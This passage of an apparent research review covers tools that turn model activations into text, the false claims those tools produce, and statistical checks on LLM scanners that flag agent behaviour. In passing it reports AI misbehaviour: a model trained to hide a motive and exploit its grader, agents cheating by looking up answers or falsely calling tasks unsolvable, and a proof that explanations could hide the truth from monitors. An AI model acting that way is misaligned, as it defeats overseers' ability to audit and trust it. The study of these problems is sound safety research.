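### When the published answer is doubtful

Earlier researchers had labelled one head in the small model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label may still describe the head's most common behaviour, but an agent graded against published answers would lose marks for noticing that the label is incomplete.

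As a partial remedy, they propose a score based on swapping heads. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the network's predictions, so the size of the change measures how different the heads are. The researchers use these differences to score how well an agent has sorted the heads into groups. For each head,

score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is the head's average difference from the rest of its own group and b is its average difference from the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 if the groups are distinct and negative if the head seems to belong elsewhere. The table gives the average over all heads in a circuit.

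| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both automated versions did better than random grouping but usually worse than the published groups. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores tended to agree more with the published groups, which suggests the score measures something real.

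The score removes the need for a human answer, but it doesn't detect memorisation, because an agent that remembered the published groups would score well. It also doesn't cover the descriptions, so an agent could group the heads correctly and describe every group wrongly.

### Models trained to read activations

Instead of running experiments, some researchers train a model, called a verbaliser, to take activations as input and describe them in words.

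One such method is LatentQA. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers give the target model a prompt that sets up a property, such as a goal or a persona, and record the resulting activations. They then train the verbaliser to answer questions about that property from the activations. Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained verbalisers on a wider range of tasks, including classification and predicting the text around an activation. They call the trained verbalisers activation oracles. In one example, the target model plays Taboo, hinting at the secret word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle reveals both the word and the model's goal.

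These methods need training examples with known answers. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid this by checking whether a second model, the reconstructor, can rebuild the activation from the verbaliser's text. The score is

variance explained = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activation / error of always guessing the average activation)

where both errors are average squared distances. A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

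Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, first had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. Training both models on these guesses typically gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training, which rewarded the verbaliser for text that led to better reconstructions, raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

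### What the activations add

A verbaliser can answer correctly without revealing anything about how the target works. Activations contain a lot of information about the text the target is reading, so the verbaliser may in effect recover that text and answer from its own general knowledge.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether explainers describe the model or repeat what they know. They used questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency is used in a country named in the text. The same model served as the target and as the verbaliser, which describes the target's activations in words. They compared two methods with a baseline that received the text but no activations. One of the methods, Patchscopes, inserts an activation into a model's processing without training the model to read it.

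| Average accuracy | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LatentQA | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activations | 64% | 68% |

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text. Its average accuracy was again 64%. Questions like these therefore can't show whether a verbaliser has learned anything beyond what the target was reading. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) cites the same problem as a reason activation oracles are hard to evaluate.

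In a harder test, Li and colleagues trained the target on facts about invented people that the verbaliser had never seen. In the first version, the facts fitted stereotypes associated with each person's name, and the LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the facts so that they no longer fitted the names, its accuracy fell to 3%. The verbalisers' answers then matched the original stereotypes better than the facts the target had learned. In a third version, with fictional attributes as well as fictional people, accuracy was 0% on all six questions.

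The 0% result is less conclusive than it looks because the activations that the verbaliser read may not have contained the facts in a usable form, even though the target had learned them. In a related experiment with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier trained on the activations got only 18% to 38% right.

The reverse test is stronger evidence that verbalisers use their own knowledge. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser, but not the target, on the fictional facts. A verbaliser that reported only the target's knowledge should have got every answer wrong, but the LatentQA verbaliser got 12% to 45% right, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, which wouldn't describe the target's knowledge either.

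These experiments used 8-billion-parameter models and did not include activation oracles or NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by about 10%. When asked about a response to a request for help bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers argue that an oracle can build a plausible answer around the question it is asked, whereas an NLA receives no question about the particular activation.

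### Why false text can rebuild an activation

NLAs still make things up. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a text stating that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then offered two other surnames. All of these were wrong, but the explanation correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name. That may be enough for the reconstructor to get close to the original activation, in which case training rewards the explanation despite the false names.

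*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that this is a general problem. The reconstructor needs text that identifies the activation, and a false description can do that. In the paper's example, an explanation makes two claims, that an internal state responds to words such as "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the state. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new words changed the rebuilt activation. Changing the state and observing the model's output would better test which claim is true.

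Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. In a simple version of the argument, V(h) is the verbaliser's text for an activation h, R is the reconstructor, and S is a rule that swaps "agrees" with "refuses" wherever either appears. Suppose a new verbaliser writes S(V(h)), and a new reconstructor applies S again before reading the text. The rebuilt activation is then

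R(S(S(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The reconstruction and its score are unchanged, but a person reading the new text would think the model agrees when it actually refuses.

The proof shows only that a private code is possible. NLAs start from English summaries, and training penalizes them for drifting far from that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, which is evidence against a private code. False details that still point to the right subject seem to be a more common problem.

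In *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained one natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B on Claude's usual guesses and another on guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. Their final scores were almost the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but Claude judged only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and 0.7% of the second's to be true of the text.

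Training did remove some irrelevant content. In another run, Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every initial guess declaring that Carthage must be destroyed. The sentence disappeared from the NLA's explanations within 100 training steps, probably because it was the same every time and so didn't help the reconstructor tell activations apart. A false statement that varies with the text can help it do so, because the reconstructor can learn which false statements go with which activations.

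The few true parts may also account for much of the score. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the end of the text correctly. An NLA trained on only the last paragraph of Claude's normal guesses, which is about the final token, scored 0.67.

### Useful explanations with unsupported claims

Lek and colleagues measured separately how useful explanations were and how well the original text supported them. One judge saw only the explanation and had to identify properties of the text, such as its topic or tense, or pick the text's true continuation from ten options. Another judge checked each claim in the explanation against the text. The table gives the results for the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models.

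| Target model | Text properties identified | Continuation identified | Claims the text did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 98% | 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 97% | 83% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 86% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83% | 99% | 76% |

The last column includes both claims that the text contradicts and claims that it does not confirm, so it isn't the rate of false claims about the target model. For example, a correct claim about what the model was going to write next could count as unsupported. A language model made all of these judgements, so the exact figures are also uncertain.

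Lek and colleagues then trained new NLAs for three models. As reconstruction improved, the judge got better at using the explanations to distinguish between closely related texts. But an index of unsupported claims and writing defects also rose, and its correlation with the reconstruction score was 0.78 to 0.96. These correlations don't prove that better reconstruction causes more unsupported claims, since any two measures that rise steadily during training will be correlated. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat for their Claude NLAs.

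Neither result supports the idea that training for better reconstruction will remove false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had some reason to hope it would, because deleting a true claim from an explanation harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. However, deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one, which suggests that related falsehoods help the reconstructor.

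Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the usual training rewards only a better single guess at the activation. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. An explanation that correctly rules out north and south is informative, but the best single guess is still zero, the average of east and west, so its expected error doesn't change. The verbaliser therefore gets no reward for this information.

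Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards the verbaliser for text that helps remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either north or east, an explanation that rules out north is now useful. The share of unsupported claims was lower than with their own NLAs trained in the usual way, falling from 84% to 72% for Qwen, 78% to 61% for Gemma and 81% to 73% for Apertus. The explanations remained about as useful overall, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

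### Evidence that the explanations carry real information

The developers' best evidence comes from changing the target model's activations and from checking what NLAs suggest against other sources. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, an NLA explanation suggested that the model planned to end with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation to refer to a mouse instead, rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to Claude's original activation. About half the time, this changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house".

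In a second experiment, Claude gave even numbers when asked for an odd one, because its instructions included a rule that rewarded even numbers. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the difference in the same way. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal link between the internal state and the answer. But they point out that the edit may work much like a new instruction, so the result does not prove that the original state was a belief about rewards.

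NLAs also gave the researchers a lead they could check. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began. The researchers suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

In an auditing test, an agent had to find the hidden motive of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. The verbaliser started as a copy of this model, so it may have supplied some of the answer from its own knowledge. An NLA trained on a later layer also started as a copy of the model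 but did not mention the scoring system, which suggests that the activations mattered too.

Tests with Taboo avoid much of this problem, because neither the visible text nor a verbaliser built for the original model should contain the secret word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) compared the activations of models trained to play Taboo with those of the original models. Given these differences, NLAs produced explanations that revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo models. Hints in a conversation could help a verbaliser guess the word, but comparing the two models should remove much of what both learned from the same text.

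NLA explanations of a model's thoughts are harder to confirm. They suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The rate also tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. This is evidence that the NLA detects some difference between tests and real use. But as Šekrst and Geld object, the results would be the same if the model only represented that a prompt looks artificial and had no belief about being tested.

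Denamganaï tested whether explanations help a reader tell a true account from a similar false one. For about 95 conversations with each of two models, Qwen and Gemma, a language model acting as judge had to pick out the true summary from versions with one or two altered claims. A score of 0% means the judge did no better than with mismatched explanations, and 100% means a perfect ranking. The judge scored 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma with NLA explanations, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself. It scored 19% with an activation oracle's answers, although the oracle received only a general request, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

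The explanations worked much better for identifying the conversation they came from, with scores of 58% to 74% for Qwen. They are therefore more useful for finding a topic to investigate than for checking a particular claim.

Readers can check what was in a conversation from the transcript, without an NLA. Denamganaï therefore also tested whether NLA explanations reveal when a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer, which readers can't determine from the transcript. The models answered multiple-choice questions with the hint and then without it, to show whether it had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect the hint's effect in the activations, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint.

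## Controls that catch false patterns

Different kinds of false pattern need different controls, depending on where the claim came from. If researchers have defined a behaviour in advance, such as refusal, people can label examples of it and count the scanner's errors. When the pattern came from an analyst model, researchers must first check whether it exists.

### Checking a scanner against human labels

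To validate a scanner, Dubois and colleagues run it, sample its verdicts, have people label the same transcripts, and compare their labels with the scanner's verdicts. The sample should cover every category the scanner can assign, confident and uncertain verdicts, and both successful and failed runs. The labellers should not see the scanner's verdicts, and they should read the transcripts in random order because the order can influence their labels.

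Recall is hard to measure when the behaviour is rare. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 transcripts involved cheating, and the scanner flagged 590 transcripts, including 95 of the real cases. If people label 100 flagged and 100 unflagged transcripts, they will find about 16 real cases in the first group and probably none in the second. But finding none in 100 is compatible with cheating in up to about 3% of the unflagged transcripts. At that rate, the scanner would have missed roughly 280 cases among the 9,410 unflagged transcripts, and its recall would be only 25%. To show that recall is at least 80%, people would have to read about 1,200 unflagged transcripts without finding a case.

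Dubois and colleagues suggest running a broader scanner first and having people read what it flags. For instance, to find agents that cheat by looking up answers, the scanner would flag any use of the internet. People then find more real cases per hour of reading, but they won't see any that the scanner missed.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend testing the final scanner on transcripts that played no part in its design. The refusal scanner in the guide by Dubois and colleagues shows why this can be difficult. Its F1 score was almost perfect, but when the researchers reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents gave up, claiming the task was unsolvable. Their definition of indirect refusal did not cover this, and the score had not revealed the gap, probably because the human labels followed the same definition. They widened the definition and ran the scanner again on the same labelled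 set, which was no longer an independent test.

When researchers replace the model behind the scanner, they can test the new version on the same labelled transcripts. They need new labels if the target model changes, because the new model's transcripts may contain behaviour or phrasing that the old set lacks.

Dubois and colleagues also have the scanner write out its reasoning and cite the relevant messages before it gives a verdict. A program can then check whether each quoted passage exists, which catches invented quotations with almost no effort. A person still has to judge whether a genuine passage supports the verdict.

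### A second model call that reviews the flags

A second reading made one account of the Hugging Face attack less accurate, and panels of graders often share errors. A second call can still help if people first find out what the first call gets wrong.

Dunivin and colleagues did this with their labels for emails about software projects, auditing 60 positive labels in each of six categories. For the four categories with the most false positives, they then used a second call to the same model, GPT-4o, to check for the kinds of error they had found. The second call received the email and the first call's reasons, and was supposed to withdraw a label only if none of the reasons held up. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

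| Category | False positives removed | Real cases wrongly removed | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 27 of 32 | 7 of 28 | 47% | 81% |
| Technical and market appeal | 21 of 28 | 2 of 32 | 53% | 81% |
| Cultural alignment | 12 of 16 | 3 of 44 | 73% | 91% |
| Policy compliance | 7 of 12 | 0 of 48 | 80% | 91% |

Precision rose in every category, but in one, the second call also discarded a quarter of the real cases. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers had used the same audited labels to identify the errors. The second call also reviews only positives, so it can't recover cases that the first call missed. Dunivin and colleagues therefore suggest making the first call over-inclusive and using the second to remove false positives. This takes little extra compute when positives are rare. In their data, the second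 call processed only 15% of the passages.

### Correcting a rate for known errors

Even a scanner with many false flags can give a usable estimate of how common a behaviour is, if researchers know its error rates. The flagged transcripts are a mixture of real cases and clean transcripts that the scanner flags by mistake:

observed rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

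Solving for the true rate gives the correction used earlier in the cheating example:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula in this way for language-model judges. Statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

In that example, an error of one percentage point in the false positive rate doubled the estimate. The same error matters much less when the behaviour is common. If the true rate is 20% and the scanner's false positive rate is 6% rather than the assumed 5%, the corrected estimate is 20.9%.

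Measuring a false positive rate precisely takes many labels. In the cheating example, people would have to label about 9,000 clean transcripts, almost the entire dataset, to keep error in that rate from shifting the 1% estimate by more than half a percentage point.

Researchers with fewer labels can at least report the uncertainty. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs of review comments as similar or dissimilar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly matched 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar ones. With only three errors, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The researchers therefore recalculated their results 10,000 times, randomly varying both the error rates and the sample of papers, and used the spread of the results as a confidence interval.

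The correction becomes unstable when recall is close to the false positive rate, because it then divides by a number near zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). It also fails when a scanner flags nothing. In one test described in *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge of transaction-handling agents reported no defects, which left nothing to correct. The judge's recall was about 20%. By the paper's rough calculation, a judge with recall that low could report defects in 10% of cases when the true rate was between 29% and 56%.

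Comparisons between models need this correction too, even when the judge treats both models alike. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. With this judge, a model that is right 50% of the time would score 60% and one that is right 90% of the time would score 84%, so a true gap of 40 percentage points would look like 24. Correcting both scores with these error rates restores the gap only if the rates hold for both models, so researchers should measure them separately for each model.

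### Combining a few human labels with many model labels

Prediction-powered inference corrects a rate without separate estimates of recall and the false positive rate. People label a small random sample, a model labels everything, and the researchers use the sample to measure how far the model's labels are off on average. One common version is

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (model's rate in the other transcripts − model's rate in the sample)

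where λ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the model's labels receive. For example, people might find cheating in 19% of 500 transcripts, while the model flags 22% of the same 500 and 23% of the rest. With λ at 1, the estimate is 19 + (23 − 22), or 20%. The model's tendency to flag too much cancels out, and its labels still help by suggesting that the sample contained slightly less cheating than the rest.

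The benefit of adding a model's labels depends on how common the behaviour is. If the model labels 10,000 transcripts with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, combining its labels with 500 human labels is about as precise as using 1,600 human labels alone when the true rate is 20%. When the true rate is 1%, the combination is only as precise as about 580 human labels. At 1%, giving the model's labels full weight would be worse than ignoring them, because its many false positives would add more noise than information. Researchers therefore choose λ, the weight given to the model's labels, to minimise the uncertainty.

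A model judge that often disagrees with people saves little human labeling. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68% of comparisons between chatbots. If each side wins half the time, labels of that quality reduce the number of human labels needed by at most about 13%. The paper describes a classifier trained to predict where the model and people will agree.

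Most versions of the method also assume that researchers choose which cases to label without regard to earlier results, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out. Researchers who keep labelling wherever the scanner looks wrong need a version that accounts for those choices, such as confidence-driven inference, which Baumann and colleagues tested.

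### Proposing a pattern on one half and testing it on the other

The simplest protection against false patterns is to test any pattern an analyst model finds on data the model has not read. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that did this. The system compared two collections of text for a stated purpose, such as finding out what passengers disliked about two airlines. GPT-3 read samples from half of the data and proposed 60 differences, and the researchers kept the other half for the final test.

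The system produced 3,296 findings across 675 comparisons. The researchers could afford to have people test 21 of them, at a cost of about $1,500, and 13 passed. They had picked findings that seemed likely to pass, so this pass rate is a poor estimate for the other 3,275.

Before the human test, a second language model filtered the proposals using the same half of the data that had suggested them. It overestimated the differences in all five examples that the researchers describe in detail. For example, it estimated that complaints about legroom were roughly 38 percentage points more common in reviews of Air Canada's low-price airline than in reviews of its main one. When people labeled the unused half, the difference was 16 points. Some of the overestimate probably came from testing a pattern on the data that suggested it, and some from the model's errors.

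*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to compare a model with a modified version of itself. Both versions answer the same prompts. GPT-5 reads 20 pairs of answers on one topic and describes how the two versions' answers differ. A cheaper model then uses that description to score unseen answers, one at a time, from 0 to 100 on how well each fits the first version. It isn't told which version wrote each answer. If the description captures a real difference, answers from the first version should tend to score higher.

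The researchers split the data by prompt, so that all answers to the same question end up in the same half. The same precaution matters for agents, because repeated attempts at one task can be very similar.

The tests cost about nine cents per description. In one case, the researchers had changed ten facts in a model, including one about the capital of Albania. The modified model then brought up politics in Albania, Belarus and the USSR when asked about unrelated subjects. A standard yes-or-no personality test had shown almost no change. A description can pass the tests and still contain false details, because they check only whether the description as a whole helps to tell the versions apart.

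### Allowing for the number of hypotheses

When researchers test many hypotheses on new data, some false ones will still pass by chance. Researchers often control the false discovery rate, the average share of accepted hypotheses that are false. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks hypotheses from smallest to largest p-value, the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if no pattern exists. With 20 hypotheses and a target rate of 10%, the limit is 0.5% for the smallest p-value, 1% for the second smallest, 1.5% for the third, and so on. The researcher finds the last p-value in the ranking that is within its limit, then accepts that hypothesis and every one ranked above it.

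In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often findings are false without such tests. They had language-model agents look for patterns in another model's behaviour, such as the dishes for which it writes longer recipes in French than in English. They then tried to replicate each finding with 100 new queries. About 40% to 95% of the findings were false, depending on the method.

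Next they spent half of the query budget on proposing patterns and half on testing them. Since the proposed patterns could overlap, they used a version of the correction that works even when the tests are related. It replaces p-values with e-values, which average at most 1 when no pattern exists, so a large e-value is evidence of a pattern. For a limit of K hypotheses and a target rate of α, it accepts the k findings with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which

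k × (the k-th largest e-value) / K ≥ 1 / α

With K at 20 and α at 10%, a single finding needs an e-value of at least 200 to pass, but ten findings can all pass if each has an e-value of at least 20. This correction brought the false discovery rate down to around the 10% target, but it also reduced the number of true findings by 36% on average.

Madras and colleagues suspected that part of this loss came from having to set K in advance. Their method, DISCO, adjusts to the number of hypotheses it actually tests and drops weak ones early. On text tasks, it found an average of 7.1 true patterns and almost no false ones, compared with 4.0 true patterns for the best method that relied on an agent's judgement and had the same query budget. Careful testing therefore doesn't have to reduce the number of discoveries. However, DISCO has to send new queries to the target model, so researchers who have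 only an archive of old transcripts must split the archive instead.

### Comparisons where no difference exists

Researchers can measure how often an analyst model invents differences by splitting one agent's transcripts into two random halves and telling the model that they came from two agents. The halves may differ slightly by chance, but any claim that the agents behave differently is false. If the model confidently reports a main difference in eight of ten such splits, a similar report about two real agents is weak evidence that they differ. The Hugging Face investigators could have run this test on the analyst model that reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

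The sceptics' null comparison tests a particular difference between two groups of transcripts by shuffling transcripts between the groups and repeating the analysis. If the groups come from two agents that attempted the same tasks, swapping labels within each task is better, because neither group can then end up with more of the hard tasks. *Does a Large Language Model Really Speak in Human-Like Language?* (2025) does the equivalent for paired texts. In each round, it randomly keeps or reverses each pair and recalculates the difference. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the difference is larger than in the real data.

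For an open-ended search, each shuffle has to repeat the whole procedure, including proposing candidate patterns, and record a number such as the largest difference found. Shuffling only for the final test would ignore the chance that the search found a large difference by luck. A p-value of 5% needs at least 19 shuffles, because the real result must rank first among 20 results.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) applies the shuffled-label test to classifiers of brain recordings. One classifier scored 0.836 at separating people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people, where 0.5 is chance. With shuffled labels the average score was 0.503, and none of 100 shuffles matched the real score. Another classifier scored 0.670 at separating two kinds of dementia, but about nine of the 100 shuffles scored at least as high.

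Passing this test does not rule out another cause for the difference. If one agent ran on a slower server, its transcripts would contain more time-outs, and shuffling would correctly show that the two groups differ, but not that the agent caused the difference. The randomised networks that Heap and colleagues used to test explanation scores have a similar purpose and limit.

### Planting a difference

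An analyst model that never reported a difference would pass every test on data that contains no differences. Researchers therefore also need to plant known differences and see whether the model finds them.

Pope and colleagues instructed one copy of a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas in turn, and compared it with an unmodified copy on prompts about the other 35. They did this four times per persona, and every run produced at least one validated description that matched the persona. On average, 65% of topics produced a match. Nearly all the others also produced a description that passed the statistical test, but it typically described a related, less specific trait. A description can therefore pass the test because of a real difference without identifying what changed.

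They also tested a case with few differences to find, using a model trained to forget Harry Potter. On the persona prompts, none of the 135 proposed differences passed. On a set of sentences to complete, an average of 10 out of 50 passed, mostly because the modified model gave vaguer or less accurate answers. This is good evidence that the method doesn't routinely invent differences, although comparing two identical models would have been a cleaner test.

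Zhong and colleagues made their planted differences harder to find by adding a more obvious distraction. If the goal was to compare topics, one collection might be mostly about sport and the other about art, with the distraction that one was in English and the other in French. GPT-4 named the right difference 8% of the time when the system picked one of its proposals at random, and 27% of the time when the system picked the proposal that scored best in the automated check.

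Planted cases can also be too easy, like the inserted errors that Xu and Gao studied, so a high score on them may not predict performance on natural cases.

### Changing the supposed cause

None of these tests shows why two groups differ. Kirgis and colleagues advise against causal claims without an experiment or something close to one. They recommend first counting how often the behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs. If a behaviour thought to cause failure is more common in successful runs, it is probably poorly defined or something else is affecting the results.

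Their study of an airline customer-service test shows why removing cases is weaker evidence than changing the cause. They looked for tasks that agents almost never solved, gave two language models the logs and official answers but not the scores, and checked the models' judgements by hand. They concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks had flaws. Without those tasks, the average rate of solving a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. But removing tasks that agents usually fail would raise the average even if the tasks were sound, so the result depends on the manual check. Repairing the tasks and rerunning the agents would test more directly whether the flaws caused the failures.

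An agent may succeed on a second attempt by luck, so researchers should restart some runs with the supposed cause changed and, for comparison, others with nothing changed. Investigators can't rerun an incident like the Hugging Face attack, so they have to rely more on questions they can answer from records, as Wijk and colleagues did when they traced messages to their authors.

### One comparison from claim to verdict

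In a sample request about two Codex models, Transluce tells its agent to find tasks on which the newer model does worse, then compare that model's failed runs with the older model's successes. Choosing tasks this way can leave the agent with many failures to explain even when the models don't differ. If two identical models each tried every task once and succeeded half the time, the first would fail where the second succeeded on a quarter of the tasks. Transluce also tells the agent to check whether avoiding those failures mattered to the successful runs. This check is useful, but it still relies on the agent's judgment.

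An invented example shows how the controls can be used together. Models A and B attempt the same 800 tasks. A solves 60% and B solves 52%, and the researchers ask an analyst model why. They set aside 400 tasks at random and let the analyst model read only the transcripts from the other 400. It proposes ten reasons, and the first is that B gives up after a failed command.

The researchers turn this reason into a yes-or-no question, remove the models' names and run a scanner with that question on the 400 unused tasks. It flags 34% of B's runs and 18% of A's. When they randomly swap the model labels within tasks 1,000 times, the gap is never that large. The p-value is therefore below 0.5%, the threshold for the smallest p-value when testing ten hypotheses with a target false discovery rate of 5%.

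The scanner might still be misreading B's style. To check, people read all 208 flagged transcripts, mixed with 100 unflagged ones from each model, without knowing which model wrote each transcript or whether the scanner had flagged it. They confirm 72 of B's 136 flags and 36 of A's 72. In many of the false alarms, B wrote that it could not continue but then tried again. The readers also find three missed cases among B's unflagged transcripts and one among A's. Scaling these misses up to all unflagged transcripts, the researchers estimate that B gives up in about 20% of runs and A in about 10%, so a gap remains, but it is about 10 percentage points rather than 16.

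B might have failed those tasks anyway. To check, the researchers restart each confirmed run just after the failed command, once unchanged and once with an instruction to try another approach. B succeeds in 6 of its 72 runs without the instruction and 18 with it, while A succeeds in 3 of its 36 without it and 9 with it. B therefore completes 12 more tasks with the instruction and A completes 6 more, which would narrow the 8-point gap between them by about 1.5 points. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be as large as 4 points.

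The researchers can report that B gives up about twice as often as A, but not that this is the main reason for B's lower score. At ten minutes per transcript, the human reading takes 68 hours, whereas reading all 1,600 transcripts would take 267.

### What each control catches and misses

| Control | Failure it catches | Failure it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind human labels | False flags and missed cases | A flawed definition that the labellers share | Many hours of reading, especially to measure recall for rare behaviour |
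| Cited passages | Invented content | Omissions and misread passages | Very little if a program checks the quotations |
| Second-pass critique | Known, recurring kinds of false flag | Cases the first pass missed | A human audit, one extra call per flag and some lost real cases |
| Prevalence correction | A rate distorted by known error rates | Error rates that change between models or datasets | Human labels for both real and clean cases |
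| Prediction-powered inference | Average bias in the model's labels | Errors in individual transcripts | A random sample of human labels |
| Proposing on one half, testing on the other | Patterns that fit one sample by chance | Consistent scanner bias and wrong causes | Less data for discovery |
| Two random halves of one group | A tendency to invent differences | Bias triggered by real differences in style | Several repeats of the analysis |
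| Shuffled group labels | Differences that the search could find by chance | Other differences between the groups, such as slower servers | At least 19 repeats for a p-value of 5% |
| Planted cases | Failure to find real differences | Failure on subtler, natural cases | Work to create realistic examples |
| Correction for the number of hypotheses | Lucky results among many tests | Biased measurements and tests nobody counted | Some true findings, or more data to keep them |
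| Rerun with the supposed cause changed | Wrong causes | Side effects of the change itself | Access to the target model and repeated runs |
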